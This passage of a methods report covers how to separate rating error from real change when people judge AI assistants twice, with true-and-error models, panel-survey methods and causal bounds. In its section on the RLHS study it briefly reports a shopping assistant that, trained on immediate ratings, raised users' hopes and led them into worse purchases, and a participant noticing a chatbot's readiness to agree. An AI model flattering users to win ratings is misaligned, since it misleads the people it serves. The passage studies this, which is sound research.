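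Every repeat rating in the study followed a triggering email, so there is no baseline for ordinary rating noise. An email also didn't necessarily mean that the participant had learned anything, because the extension matched emails to conversations by topic and shared words. The researchers describe a match as a cue for reflection, not as evidence that an outcome had occurred.

Other features of the study could have lowered the ratings. The second prompt showed the original exchange with a summary of what the participant had done since, and asked whether they would now rate it differently, which invites a change. Participants also filled in a daily survey about their AI use. One said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them. That awareness could lower trust even in answers that had turned out well.

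Some of the changes were probably informed. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers could also have requested second ratings at random times, with no email. The two sets of conversations would still differ, since people who book a trip get a confirmation email and people who drop the idea don't. But those ratings would show how much people's opinions change on their own.

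### Rating a shopping assistant before and after the outcome

In Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, the evidence that information changed people's ratings is stronger. The researchers suspected that training on immediate ratings teaches a chatbot to raise people's hopes, because people give their ratings before they find out whether the advice was good. They trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. (Another language model supplied the ratings for training.)

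They then randomly assigned 200 people to the two assistants. Each person had to find a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated their satisfaction again.

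| Assistant trained on | First rating | Second rating | Buyers who returned the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Satisfaction fell by 1.09 points with the first assistant and rose by 0.02 with the second. Participants in both groups answered the same two questions within about five minutes, so being asked again can't explain the difference. The first assistant's advice led to worse purchases, and people lowered their ratings when they found out.

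However, buyers in the second group also learned the outcome, so it isn't a repeat-only group. Its average could have stayed steady even if many buyers changed their ratings, with pleased buyers raising theirs and disappointed ones lowering theirs. The published averages aren't enough to tell how many people in either group changed their rating, or how many would have changed it without any news.

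The participants who chose not to buy learned nothing between the two ratings, but Liang and colleagues don't report that group's ratings separately. The group would make a poor baseline anyway because its members selected themselves, perhaps because they already distrusted the assistant. Randomly withholding the outcome from some of the buyers until after the second rating would have provided a proper repeat-only group with very little extra effort.

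### A comparison group that watched a video

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, did include a group much like this. They studied whether talking to a chatbot prepares people for a political discussion. The 1,173 participants read a neutral summary of a policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public, and rated their agreement from 1 to 7. They were then randomly assigned to spend seven minutes reflecting on their view with a chatbot, answering similar written questions alone, or watching an unrelated video. Everyone rated their agreement again before any group discussion.

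| Activity between the ratings | Changed their rating | Changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| Written reflection alone | 23.0% | 7.4% |
| Reflection with a chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% |

Changing sides here means moving between support, neutrality and opposition, so it includes some changes that wouldn't count as reversals on a yes-or-no question.

The people who watched the video come closest to being a repeat-only group. Those who reflected alone received no new facts either, but they were told to examine their assumptions and imagine the opposing view. Using the reflection group as the baseline would subtract the effect of deliberate thought as well as ordinary noise.

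In the chatbot group, 13.8% changed sides, but so did 6.4% of those who watched an unrelated video. Without the video group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the full 13.8%. The difference is 7.4 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 12. Reflecting alone added only 1 point (−3 to 5), which could easily be chance.

The 6.4% baseline is specific to this study. Participants gave their second rating only minutes after the first, so many could probably remember their first answer, and the video left them little chance to think about the policy. With a week between ratings, people would be more likely to forget their first answer and would have more time to think about the policy, so the baseline would probably be higher.

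The group discussion that followed shows how a control group can stop working as a baseline. Between the first rating and the end of the discussion, ratings moved by an average of 0.73 points in the chatbot group, 0.76 in the written reflection group and 0.79 in the video group. By then everyone had heard other people's arguments, and the video group's ratings had moved about as much as the others'. If Li and colleagues had waited until the end to ask for a second rating, they would have found no sign that the chatbot had changed anyone's mind. Likewise, the repeat-only group in the invoice example has to give its second judgment before its members can talk to anyone who has read the fuller account.

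## Estimating rating error and real change from repeated answers

The informed group's reversal rate is 16 points higher than the repeat-only group's, but this difference isn't the share of people who changed their view. Errors cause reversals among people whose view stayed the same and hide some real changes. The true-and-error model, used earlier to estimate an error rate of 0.10 from the repeat-only group's 18% reversal rate, can correct for both.

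### The correction

Suppose the fuller account changes the view of a share s of the informed group, and everyone misreports their current view with probability e = 10% at each judgment. Someone whose view stays the same reverses their answer only by making exactly one error, with probability 2e(1 − e), or 18%. Someone whose view changes reverses their answer by reporting both views correctly or both incorrectly, with probability (1 − e)² + e², or 82%. The other 18% of people whose views change make exactly one error and give the same answer twice.

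Across the whole group,

reversal rate = (1 − s) × 2e(1 − e) + s × [(1 − e)² + e²]

which simplifies to

reversal rate = 2e(1 − e) + s(1 − 2e)²

In the invoice example, 0.34 = 0.18 + 0.64s, so s is 0.25. The account changed the views of 50 people, of whom 41 reversed their answers and 9 gave the same answer twice. Errors among the other 150 people produced 27 more reversals, for a total of 68.

Real change (25%) is larger than the excess (16 points) because 100 real changes add only 64 reversals. Rating errors hide the change in 18 of the 100 people, leaving 82 reversals, and 18 reversals would have occurred by mistake even if all 100 people had kept their view.

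Researchers don't need to calculate e, because (1 − 2e)² equals one minus twice the baseline reversal rate:

s = excess reversals ÷ (1 − 2 × baseline reversal rate)

The correction grows with the baseline. With a baseline of 8%, as in the surgeon dilemma, an excess of 16 points means that 19% of people changed their view, but with a baseline of 32% it means that 44% did. The division also magnifies sampling error. With 200 people in each group, the 95% interval for the 25% estimate runs from about 14% to 36%.

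This shortcut still works if some people are more careless than others, as long as careless and careful people are equally likely to change their view. If the only people who changed their view were those who never make errors, every change would show up as a reversal, and s would be just 16%.

People probably differ in how often they err. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) reanalysed data from 327 people who chose twice between each of ten pairs of gambles. The 183 people who reversed at most one of their ten choices had estimated error rates of 4% or less, while the rates for the other 144 were between 9% and 32%. Much of this gap comes from grouping people by how often they reversed their choices. If everyone had been equally careful, about 160 people would still have reversed at most one choice, compared with the 183 who did.

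### Asking twice in each session

The 25% and the error rate of 0.10 are both based on the assumption that nobody in the repeat-only group really changed their view during the week. To separate real changes from errors, *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) recommends asking each question at least twice in every session. If people hold one view throughout a short session, reversals within it can come only from errors. Any additional reversals between sessions come from real change.

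In the invoice study, participants would judge the assistant twice on the first day and twice a week later, with other behaviours in between. Suppose that 14% of the repeat-only group reverse within a session and 18% reverse between sessions. The within-session rate implies that e is about 0.08 and that (1 − 2e)² is 0.72. Real change in the repeat-only group is then (0.18 − 0.14)/0.72, or about 6%, and in the informed group it is (0.34 − 0.14)/0.72, or about 28%. The account therefore raises real change by about 22 percentage points, slightly less than the original 25.

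A researcher who asks only once per session can still give a range for how much the account increased real change. The increase is 25 points if errors cause all of the baseline reversals, and 16 points if nobody errs and real changes cause all of them. Any mixture of errors and real changes gives an increase between these limits, provided that both groups have the same constant error rate.

The gamble data fit the model well. For one of the ten pairs, 71 of the 327 people reversed their choice, 40 in one direction and 31 in the other, which is close to the even split the model predicts. If people's second choices had been unrelated to their first, about 146 would have reversed. The model passed Birnbaum's test for all ten pairs, with estimated error rates between 4% and 13%.

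People could also change their view during a session. Birnbaum and Wan simulated this with three related choices, each made twice per session. The misfit was at least 277 on an index where anything above 71 is significant, but they simulated 10,000 sessions, far more than a real study would have. If people judged a single behaviour twice, changes of view halfway through a session would look exactly like errors if equal numbers of people changed in each direction.

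### Errors that repeat themselves

Memory is a more serious problem for this design, because people who repeat an answer from memory also repeat any error in it. Suppose the true error rate is 0.10 and nobody in the repeat-only group changes their view, but half the participants repeat their earlier answer from memory within each session. Only 9% then reverse their answer within a session. If the participants have forgotten their answers a week later, 18% reverse them between sessions. The researcher would estimate an error rate of about 0.05 and conclude that 11% of the repeat-only group had really changed their view.

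The same mistake affects the informed group, so comparing the groups removes part of it. The estimated effect of the account would be 0.16/0.82, or about 20 points instead of 25. This is still within the range that a single question per session gives, but the extra questions have made the estimate worse.

Birnbaum suggests making repeats harder to recognise by separating them with many other choices and swapping which button stands for which option. This may work less well for the invoice assistant, since a story about a fraud is easier to remember than the odds of a gamble. Researchers could check by asking some participants at the end of the session what they answered the first time.

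Some errors would persist however long the delay. Someone who thinks "the company's auditor" means a government inspector may misread the description every time. Their answers would look like a stable view, and if the fuller account corrected the misreading, the correction would look like a change of view. When people repeatedly answer in categories, independent errors usually make researchers overestimate how many people changed, while persistent errors usually make them underestimate it (Bassi, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2000).

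### When the account makes the question harder

The correction assumes that the account doesn't change the error rate. If the account raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 without changing anyone's view, people reverse their answers when they err only at the first judgment (0.10 × 0.80) or only at the second (0.90 × 0.20). The reversal rate then rises from 18% to 26%, and the correction would wrongly estimate from the 8-point increase that 25 people (12.5%) had changed their view.

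Asking twice after the account reveals the problem, because the within-session reversal rate rises from 18% to 32%. If e₁ and e₂ are the error rates before and after the account, then

reversal rate = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) + s(1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

With e₁ at 0.10, the informed group's 34% could mean any of the following:

| Reversals within the session after the account | Error rate after the account (e₂) | Real change (s) |
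|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0.05 | 28% |
| 18% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 32% | 0.20 | 17% |
| 42% | 0.30 | 0% |

In the first row, the account makes the question easier, so errors cause a smaller share of the 34% and real changes cause a larger one. In the last row, the account only confuses people. We can't use the repeat-only group's answers to tell these cases apart, because that group never reads the account. Asking the informed group twice in its second session is therefore more useful than any of the other extra questions.

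Economists had a similar difficulty with the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices on two gambling problems seem to contradict each other. According to Birnbaum and Wan, the standard test for five decades compared how many people switched in each direction between the two problems. That test can give the wrong answer if people make more errors on one problem than on the other. To confirm that the paradox was real, researchers needed repeated choices and models that used them to estimate both error rates.

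### When approvers and disapprovers err at different rates

People who disapprove might be more likely to give the wrong answer than people who approve, perhaps because "approve" seems the politer option. Two judgments can't reveal this. The repeat-only group's counts (130 approve twice, 34 disapprove twice and 18 switch in each direction) fit all three of these explanations equally well:

| Error rate of true approvers | Error rate of true disapprovers | True approvers | Approve in two of three judgments | Approve in one of three |
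|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 80% | 40 people | 14 people |
| 0 | 0.35 | 60% | 19 people | 35 people |
| 0.12 | 0 | 84% | 47 people | 7 people |

The share of people who truly approve could therefore be anywhere from 60% to 84%. As with guessing and error, a third judgment would distinguish between the explanations if people's views stayed the same. Birnbaum notes that researchers can test models with a separate error rate for each view.

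The estimate of real change is much less sensitive to this than the estimate of true approval is. Let a be the error rate of true approvers and d that of true disapprovers. Each person who really moves from approval to disapproval raises the expected number of reversals by (1 − 2a)(1 − a − d). This increase is 0.64 in the first row, 0.65 in the second and 0.67 in the third. If the account only turns approvers into disapprovers, s is therefore 24% or 25% under all three explanations.

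Changes from disapproval to approval are harder to measure. If true disapprovers err 35% of the time and true approvers never do, each such change adds only 0.20 reversals. The excess of reversals could then be very small even if an account led many disapprovers to approve.

### Separating error from change with three sessions

Researchers can also separate error from change by asking the same question once in each of three sessions. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise published a method that separates a test-retest correlation into reliability, which errors reduce, and stability, which real change reduces. The method assumes that reliability is the same in every session, that errors are independent, and that change depends only on a person's current position.

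The correlation between the first two sessions is then reliability × stability from the first to the second. The correlation between the second and third has the same form. The correlation between the first and third is reliability × both stabilities, because errors enter only twice while change has two intervals in which to build up. Therefore

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃)/r₁₃

If neighbouring sessions correlate at 0.48 and the first and third at 0.43, reliability is about 0.53 and stability is about 0.90 per interval. If all three correlations were 0.53, reliability would again be 0.53, but stability would be 1, meaning that nobody moved relative to anyone else.

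In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera applied the method to 74 adults who took a knowledge test once before family planning training and twice afterwards. The invoice study could use the same order, with one judgment before the account and two after it.

These estimates can vary widely from sample to sample, though, and small departures from the assumed pattern of change can bias them badly, according to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.06. If chance raised it to 0.46, the estimated stability would rise from 0.90 to 0.96, and the apparent change would shrink by more than half.

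Latent Markov models apply the same idea to categorical answers. Three yes-or-no judgments have eight possible sequences. The researcher looks for the combination of initial shares of approvers and disapprovers, probabilities of switching views, and error rates that best reproduces the number of people who gave each sequence. Karlsson (2014), in *Measurement errors in panel surveys*, lists much the same requirements as for Heise's method: at least three measurements, independent errors, and change that depends only on the current state.

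In the simplest case, approvers and disapprovers err equally often and are equally likely to change their view. If R₁₂ is the reversal rate between the first and second judgments, and so on, then

(1 − 2e)² = (1 − 2R₁₂)(1 − 2R₂₃)/(1 − 2R₁₃)

Suppose the repeat-only group judges three times, a week apart, and 21.2% of judgments reverse from one week to the next and 24.1% from the first to the last. The formula gives an error rate of 0.10 and real change of 5% per week. Counting every reversal as real change would overestimate weekly change fourfold. The same problem affects factual data. *Poverty Dynamics Corrected for Measurement Error* analysed four rounds of income data from ten EU countries. In the four countries it examined most closely, ignoring errors would overstate movement into and out of poverty by 25% to 50%.

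Asking twice per session detects any change in the view a person holds at the time, while asking once in each of three sessions detects only changes that last. Suppose someone is in a bad mood for a whole day, disapproves of everything, and is back to normal a week later. If the researchers ask twice per session, that person's answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, so the mood counts as real change. If they ask once in each of three sessions, the unusual answer looks like an error because it doesn't carry over to the next session.

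### Do changed answers last?

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used data from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, to test whether changes in people's answers last. They analysed 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour, from views on abortion to socialising in bars. The survey interviewed three groups of people between 2006 and 2014, each three times, about two years apart.

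They compared two explanations of changed answers. If people have a settled view and sometimes depart from it, their first and second answers should predict their third equally well. If people update their views and keep the new ones, the second answer should predict better. They estimated

expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of the two. A φ of 0.5 is consistent with settled views, and a φ near 1 is consistent with lasting change.

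Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the 183 measures, about 40%. They estimated that for most measures, fewer than 1% of people had made a lasting change, and that the share was never more than 5%.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. If every change had been temporary or an error, about 129 of the 257 would still have repeated the new answer by chance. Kiley and Vaisey subtract 129 from 147 and conclude that about 18 people made a lasting change.

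This estimate is probably too low. The 110 people who went back to their first answer had presumably made temporary changes or errors, and about as many others like them would have kept the new answer by chance. Subtracting this second group leaves 37 people with lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample, which is twice the earlier estimate but still small.

The exceptions suggest that the test can detect lasting change when it happens. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when public opinion on the subject was moving quickly. For confidence in the executive branch, φ was 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of a change of president, and 0.57 in the group interviewed entirely under one president. But in the first group, the question had come to refer to a different administration, so people could change their answer without changing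 their standards.

In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted models to all three answers instead of only predicting the third. They analysed the three groups separately, which gave 536 sets of data. The model of settled views fitted better in 71% of them and the model of lasting change in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Only three measures favoured lasting change in all three groups: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

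Neither method is designed to estimate how many people changed. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that studies of personal culture (an individual's attitudes, values and habits) disagree partly because they ask whether people change, not how much. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life events, which short panels may miss.

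These results support treating most of the repeat-only group's reversals as errors or temporary changes, since few people make lasting changes even over two years. They are much weaker evidence about the informed group, because nobody gave the survey's participants a fuller account between interviews, and because views on AI behaviour are probably less settled than views on abortion.

The test based on φ would also miss some effects of the account. If the account lowered everyone's rating by the same amount, α would absorb the shift and φ would stay at 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey warn that very frequent changes also look like noise, because people who change again before the third interview don't keep their second answer.

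A third judgment would still be useful in the invoice study. Suppose the informed group judges again a week after reading the account. The 68 people who reversed at the second judgment would behave differently depending on what caused the reversals:

| Effect of the account | Expected to repeat their second answer |
|---|---|
| Changed 25% of people's views, and the changes last | 50 of 68 |
| Confused people, who are still confused a week later | 26 of 68 |
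| Confused people only on the day | 18 of 68 |
| Changed 25% of people's views, but they all change back | 18 of 68 |

In the repeat-only group, 18 of the 36 people who reversed would repeat their second answer. If well over half of those who reversed in the informed group repeat theirs, that is therefore good evidence of lasting change. The last two rows are identical, so the third judgment alone can't distinguish brief confusion from a brief change of view. Asking twice in the second session could, because confused people would often contradict themselves within that session.

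### Views that drift

With more than three sessions, researchers can study how quickly views change. The basic true-and-error model allows a person's view to differ between sessions but doesn't describe how it changes. Birnbaum and Wan's MARTER (Markov True and Error) model adds a table of probabilities for moving from one view to another between sessions, which it combines with the error rates and a theory of which views people can hold.

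For the invoice assistant, the table of probabilities needs only two numbers. Suppose each week 2% of true approvers start to disapprove and 8% of true disapprovers start to approve. About three people in the repeat-only group then move in each direction every week, so the totals stay at 160 true approvers and 40 true disapprovers. With an error rate of 0.10, 18% of answers reverse within a session, 20% after a week, 25% after four weeks and 31% after ten. The rate approaches 38.5%, which is what we would see if first answers no longer predicted later ones.

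We can therefore estimate the error rate from the reversal rate at very short gaps, and the drift from how much the reversal rate rises over longer gaps. Rehren's comparison showed little such rise for moral judgments, so views on established moral questions probably drift much more slowly than this.

Some people change abruptly. Birnbaum and Wan describe a participant who made 60 choices between gambles in each of several sessions. All 60 choices fit one set of rankings in the seventh session of the first day, and all 60 were reversed in the eighth session of a day the following week. A single change in how the person weighed prizes against probabilities could produce all 60 reversals.

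In simulations of 10,000 sessions, the researchers recovered the error rates and the probabilities of change almost exactly. Studies of individuals are much smaller, and when the researchers cut the simulated data into sets of 20 sessions, one of their tests for changing views detected change in as few as 7 of every 20 sets and the other in as few as 4. Schramm (2020) notes in *The individual true and error model* that experiments of this kind often need several sessions of an hour or more per person. Schramm's simulations gave more accurate estimates from the same number of sessions when they used every answer, rather than only the first set of answers and whether the second set matched it.

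Birnbaum and Wan propose a larger experiment similar to the invoice study. Students would spend an hour a week making choices for 20 weeks. Each hour would be divided into ten short sessions, with every question asked twice per session. A random half of the students would take a course on decision making. If the course gave them new insights, the probabilities of moving between views should change in that group but not in the other.

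### Are repeated answers independent?

The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues dispute the evidence behind this approach. The dispute began over whether people's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. To test this, Regenwetter's group counted how often each person chose each option and treated repeated choices as independent draws with fixed probabilities.

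Birnbaum objects that such totals can hide what people do in each session. For example, someone could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 sessions out of 100, and have the opposite preferences in the other 34. This person's preferences would never be transitive, but a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the same totals (66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 34% for A over C). Approval rates can hide changes in the same way.

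Regenwetter's group had 18 people choose 20 times between the gambles in each pair, all in one session. When Birnbaum reanalysed part of the data, 17 of the 18 reversed their choices more often when the repetitions were further apart in time, and the trend was significant for nine of them. If the choices were independent draws with fixed probabilities, the time between them shouldn't affect how often people reverse.

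In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, answer that Birnbaum used only a third of the data and that the result doesn't replicate in the same people's other choices. They also argue that the false-alarm rate of Birnbaum's tests is unknown. They ran an established test 540 times, once for each person and pair of gambles, and about 3% of the results were significant, no more than chance would produce. Birnbaum rejects these criticisms.

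The established test examines one pair of gambles at a time, so it can miss changes of view that affect several pairs at once. If someone randomly adopted a new attitude to risk before each round of choices, the answers for any single pair would look like independent draws, but the answers for different pairs would change together. Birnbaum and Wan simulated 20 such people. A test for reversals that increase over time flagged two, and a test for reversals that cluster across questions flagged all 20.

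The low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the choices were independent, but the reanalysis of 18 people isn't decisive either. The complete reversals in Birnbaum and Bahra's experiments are stronger evidence that some people's preferences change between sessions.

The outcome matters most for studies that follow one person through many sessions. If repeated answers were independent draws, people would reverse as often within a session as between sessions, and researchers couldn't separate errors from changes of view. Schramm points out that a near-tie between two options can appear as either a high error rate or a view that keeps changing, depending on how often people reverse within sessions compared with between them. The invoice study can check this directly if it asks twice in each session. It requires each person's errors to be independent of each other, but not their answers.

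## How many reversals the information caused, and which ones

The true-and-error model estimates that the fuller account changed the views of 50 people in the informed group. A developer may also want to know whether the account raised the reversal rate at all, what share of the group's 68 reversals it caused, and whether it caused a particular person's reversal. Researchers can answer some of these questions much more precisely than others.

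The effect on the reversal rate is the easiest to establish. The informed group's rate is 16 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 24 points. If the account had no effect, a gap this large would appear in about 3 of 10,000 studies.

The other two questions are harder because they concern what would have happened otherwise. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, give the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a large trial, 30% of people who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12% of those who didn't. That is all she needs to know to decide whether to take one. Once she has taken it and recovered, she may wonder whether the aspirin was responsible. The trial can only put the probability between 60% and 100%, because it doesn't show how many of the people who recovered after taking aspirin would have recovered without it.

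### What random assignment can establish

Researchers see what each informed participant did after reading the account, but not what the same person would have done without it. Let x be the number of people who reversed and would not have done so without the account. Because the researchers assigned people at random, about 36 of the 200 would have reversed without it, as in the repeat-only group. That determines the rest of the table:

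| | Would have reversed without the account | Would not have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed after reading it | 68 − x | x | 68 |
| Kept their answer after reading it | x − 32 | 164 − x | 132 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

No cell can be negative, so x is between 32 and 68. If x is 32, the other 36 people who reversed would have done so anyway. If x is 68, the account stopped all 36 people who would otherwise have reversed and made 68 different people reverse. The second case is far-fetched, but both produce the same reversal rates.

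Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the share x/68 the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both occurred. If r₁ is the informed group's reversal rate and r₀ the repeat-only group's, then

1 − r₀/r₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − r₀)/r₁

except that the limits can't go below 0 or above 1. In the invoice example, the lower limit is 16/34, or 47%, and the upper limit is 100%. Tian and Pearl show that these limits are the best possible without further assumptions or data. A larger study would estimate the 47% more precisely (with 200 people per group, its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 63%), but it would not close the gap between 47% and 100%. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove corresponding limits for outcomes with more than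 two values, such as changes on a rating scale.

Courts face the same problem when they decide whether a drug or a chemical made someone ill. They have often required the risk to be more than twice as high among exposed people, because the lower limit on the probability of causation is then above 50%. The ratio in the invoice example is only 1.9. But *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean court decision about smoking, points out that a ratio below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely, since the formula gives only a minimum.

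### Narrowing the range

Dawid and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes raise the lower limit by using a characteristic they recorded before the treatment. Here the obvious one is the first answer. Suppose that 54 of the informed group's 68 reversals are from approval to disapproval and 14 are the other way:

| First answer | Reversals, informed group | Reversals, repeat-only group | Share that depended on the account |
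|---|---|---|---|
| Approve (148 in each group) | 54 | 18 | 67% to 100% |
| Disapprove (52 in each group) | 14 | 18 | 0% to 100% |
| Everyone | 68 | 36 | 53% to 100% |

At least 36 of the 54 withdrawals of approval would not have happened without the account, so it caused at least 53% of all 68 reversals. The overall comparison gave a lower limit of only 32 reversals (47%) because people who first disapproved changed their judgment four fewer times than expected, which cancelled out four of the extra withdrawals.

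Researchers can lower the upper limit by measuring a step between the account and the reversal. Suppose the account can change an answer only if the reader notices how weak the assistant's evidence was. Researchers question 200 readers and find that 80 noticed. Of those 80, 46 reversed, as did 22 of the other 120. The account can't have caused those 22 reversals, so it caused at most 46 of the 68, or 68%.

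The same information allows stronger conclusions about individuals. Zhou and Sun (2026) work out the limits when every intermediate step is known, in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*. By their method, the probability that a reversal depended on the account is at least 69% for someone who noticed the weak evidence, and zero for someone who missed it. This assumes that noticing is unrelated to anything else that affects reversals, which is doubtful because attentive readers probably make fewer mistakes too.

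All these limits apply to people whom the researchers informed at random. People who look for information about an AI system themselves may react differently. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented drug trial in which 1.6% of patients died with the drug and 1.4% without it. The trial alone suggests that the drug caused at least an eighth of the deaths among those who took it. Adding invented records of patients who chose for themselves shows that the drug caused every death among those who chose to take it, because the terminally ill had avoided it.

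### Can information prevent a reversal?

Researchers can get an exact share by assuming that the account never prevents a reversal, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Then x − 32 must be zero, and exactly 47% of the reversals depended on the account. Dawid and colleagues object that data can sometimes refute this assumption but never confirm it, because it concerns what the same person would do both with and without the treatment.

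In the invoice example, the assumption is probably false. Someone who approves of the assistant might mark "disapprove" by mistake in the first week. Without the account, they would most likely correct the mistake a week later, which counts as a reversal. If they read the account and decide the assistant was wrong, they mark "disapprove" again, so the account has prevented a reversal. The drop from 18 reversals to 14 among people who first disapproved is consistent with this, but with 52 people in each group it could easily be chance.

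Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, offer a weaker assumption for outcomes that are partly random. Under this assumption, the account may prevent a reversal by chance, but it never lowers anyone's probability of reversing. Their formula gives a range of 47% to 89% for the invoice example.

The upper figure depends on a generous definition of causation. It describes a group in which 32 people reverse only because of the account, while the other 168 each have a 21% chance of reversing with or without it. About 36 of those 168 reverse. The calculation attributes 28 of these reversals to the account because those 28 people would have kept their answer if the random draw were repeated without it. By the same reasoning, an account that affected nobody would still be counted as causing some reversals. An estimate of what people learned from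 the account should exclude these chance reversals.

### Excess cases and caused cases

Even if researchers knew exactly which reversals would have happened anyway, they would not know how many the account caused. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, which the exposure helped cause. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases would have occurred anyway for another reason. In their example, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death even if the shell would otherwise have killed him.

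Greenland and Robins' main example is a group of people exposed to radiation from a weapons test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation, so six are excess cases. If the radiation caused mutations in just six people, it caused six of the 24 cases. But if it made everyone's leukaemia start five years early, it contributed to all 24. They stress that a larger study would not help, because the counts are the same either way. Only knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia could distinguish the two possibilities.

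A reversal can also have a backup cause. A participant may disapprove because the account says the evidence was thin, but without the account the same person might have reread the short description, wondered how good the evidence was and disapproved anyway. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* calls such cases redundant. The account changed this person's mind, but the reversal is not an excess case because it would have happened without the account.

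If information never prevents a reversal, there are therefore exactly 32 excess cases, but the information could have caused anywhere from 32 to 68 reversals. The excess cases matter more to a developer deciding whether to publish fuller accounts, because they show how much approval would change. The redundant cases also matter to someone asking why people withdrew their approval.

### Was one person's reversal a real change?

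To say more about individuals, researchers need a model of error as well as random assignment. Suppose the true-and-error model is right, the error rate is 0.10, and the 50 people whose views changed all began as true approvers. The expected reversals are then:

| | Approval to disapproval | Disapproval to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people whose view changed | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 110 people who still approve | 9.9 | 9.9 |
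| 40 people who still disapprove | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | 54 | 14 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reversal reflects a real change is the number of reversals in the first row divided by the total. For a move from approval to disapproval, it is 40.5/54, or 0.75. For a move from disapproval to approval, it is 0.5/14, or about 0.04, because someone who really came to disapprove would have to make a mistake in both ratings. If a report omits the direction of the reversal, the probability is 41/68, or about 0.60.

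The figures for each direction depend heavily on the assumption that everyone who changed began as an approver. If 40 people changed from approval and 10 from disapproval, the probability would be 0.71 for withdrawals of approval and 0.39 for reversals the other way, though the overall figure would still be 0.60. Researchers could detect this, because they would see 46 withdrawals and 22 reversals the other way, instead of 54 and 14. Because of sampling error, the 95% interval for the share of people who really changed was 14% to 36%, and across that interval the 0.75 for withdrawals would vary from 0.59 to 0.84.

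The calculation also treats real change as all or nothing. Under the threshold model, the account could instead have moved everyone moderately towards disapproval, so that those who happened to be near the borderline crossed it. About 101 people would then approve at the second judgment, compared with 108 if 50 people changed their view completely. A sample of 200 informed people is too small to distinguish these results reliably. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* similarly objects to labelling patients "responders" in drug trials. A trivial effect can push borderline patients past the cut-off, so the label doesn't show that the drug caused an individual's improvement. It would likewise be wrong to describe all 54 people who withdrew approval as persuaded.

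### Why 60% and 47% are both right

The 47% comes from comparing the two groups and requires no theory of why people make mistakes. It is the smallest share of the reversals that could have depended on the account, given only the overall rates. The 60% is an estimate of the share of reversals that came from people whose view had really changed, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the model.

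The two figures differ because the account prevented some reversals and caused others. Of the 50 people whose view changed, 41 reversed. If they would have made the same slips without the account, none of those 41 would have reversed, but the other 9 would have. The account therefore caused 41 reversals and prevented 9, an excess of 32. Dividing 41 by 68 gives 60%, and dividing 32 by 68 gives 47%.

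Even a real change may not be due to the account, since some people would have changed their view during the week anyway. A change the account did cause may reflect its tone rather than better understanding.

### Asking the same person again

To find out whether a drug works for one patient, a doctor can give it and withdraw it several times. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains that this is necessary because an experiment that treats each person once reveals only average effects. But such trials assume that each treatment wears off before the next, as *Response heterogeneity* notes, and a participant can't unlearn what was in the account. Researchers can instead collect repeated judgments both before and after the participant reads it.

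Suppose someone approves k times before reading the account and disapproves k times after it. A person whose view changed from approval to disapproval gives these answers by making no errors, with probability (1 − e)²ᵏ. A person whose view stayed the same has to err k times and answer correctly k times, with probability eᵏ(1 − e)ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second shows how much the answers multiply the odds of a real change:

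((1 − e)/e)ᵏ

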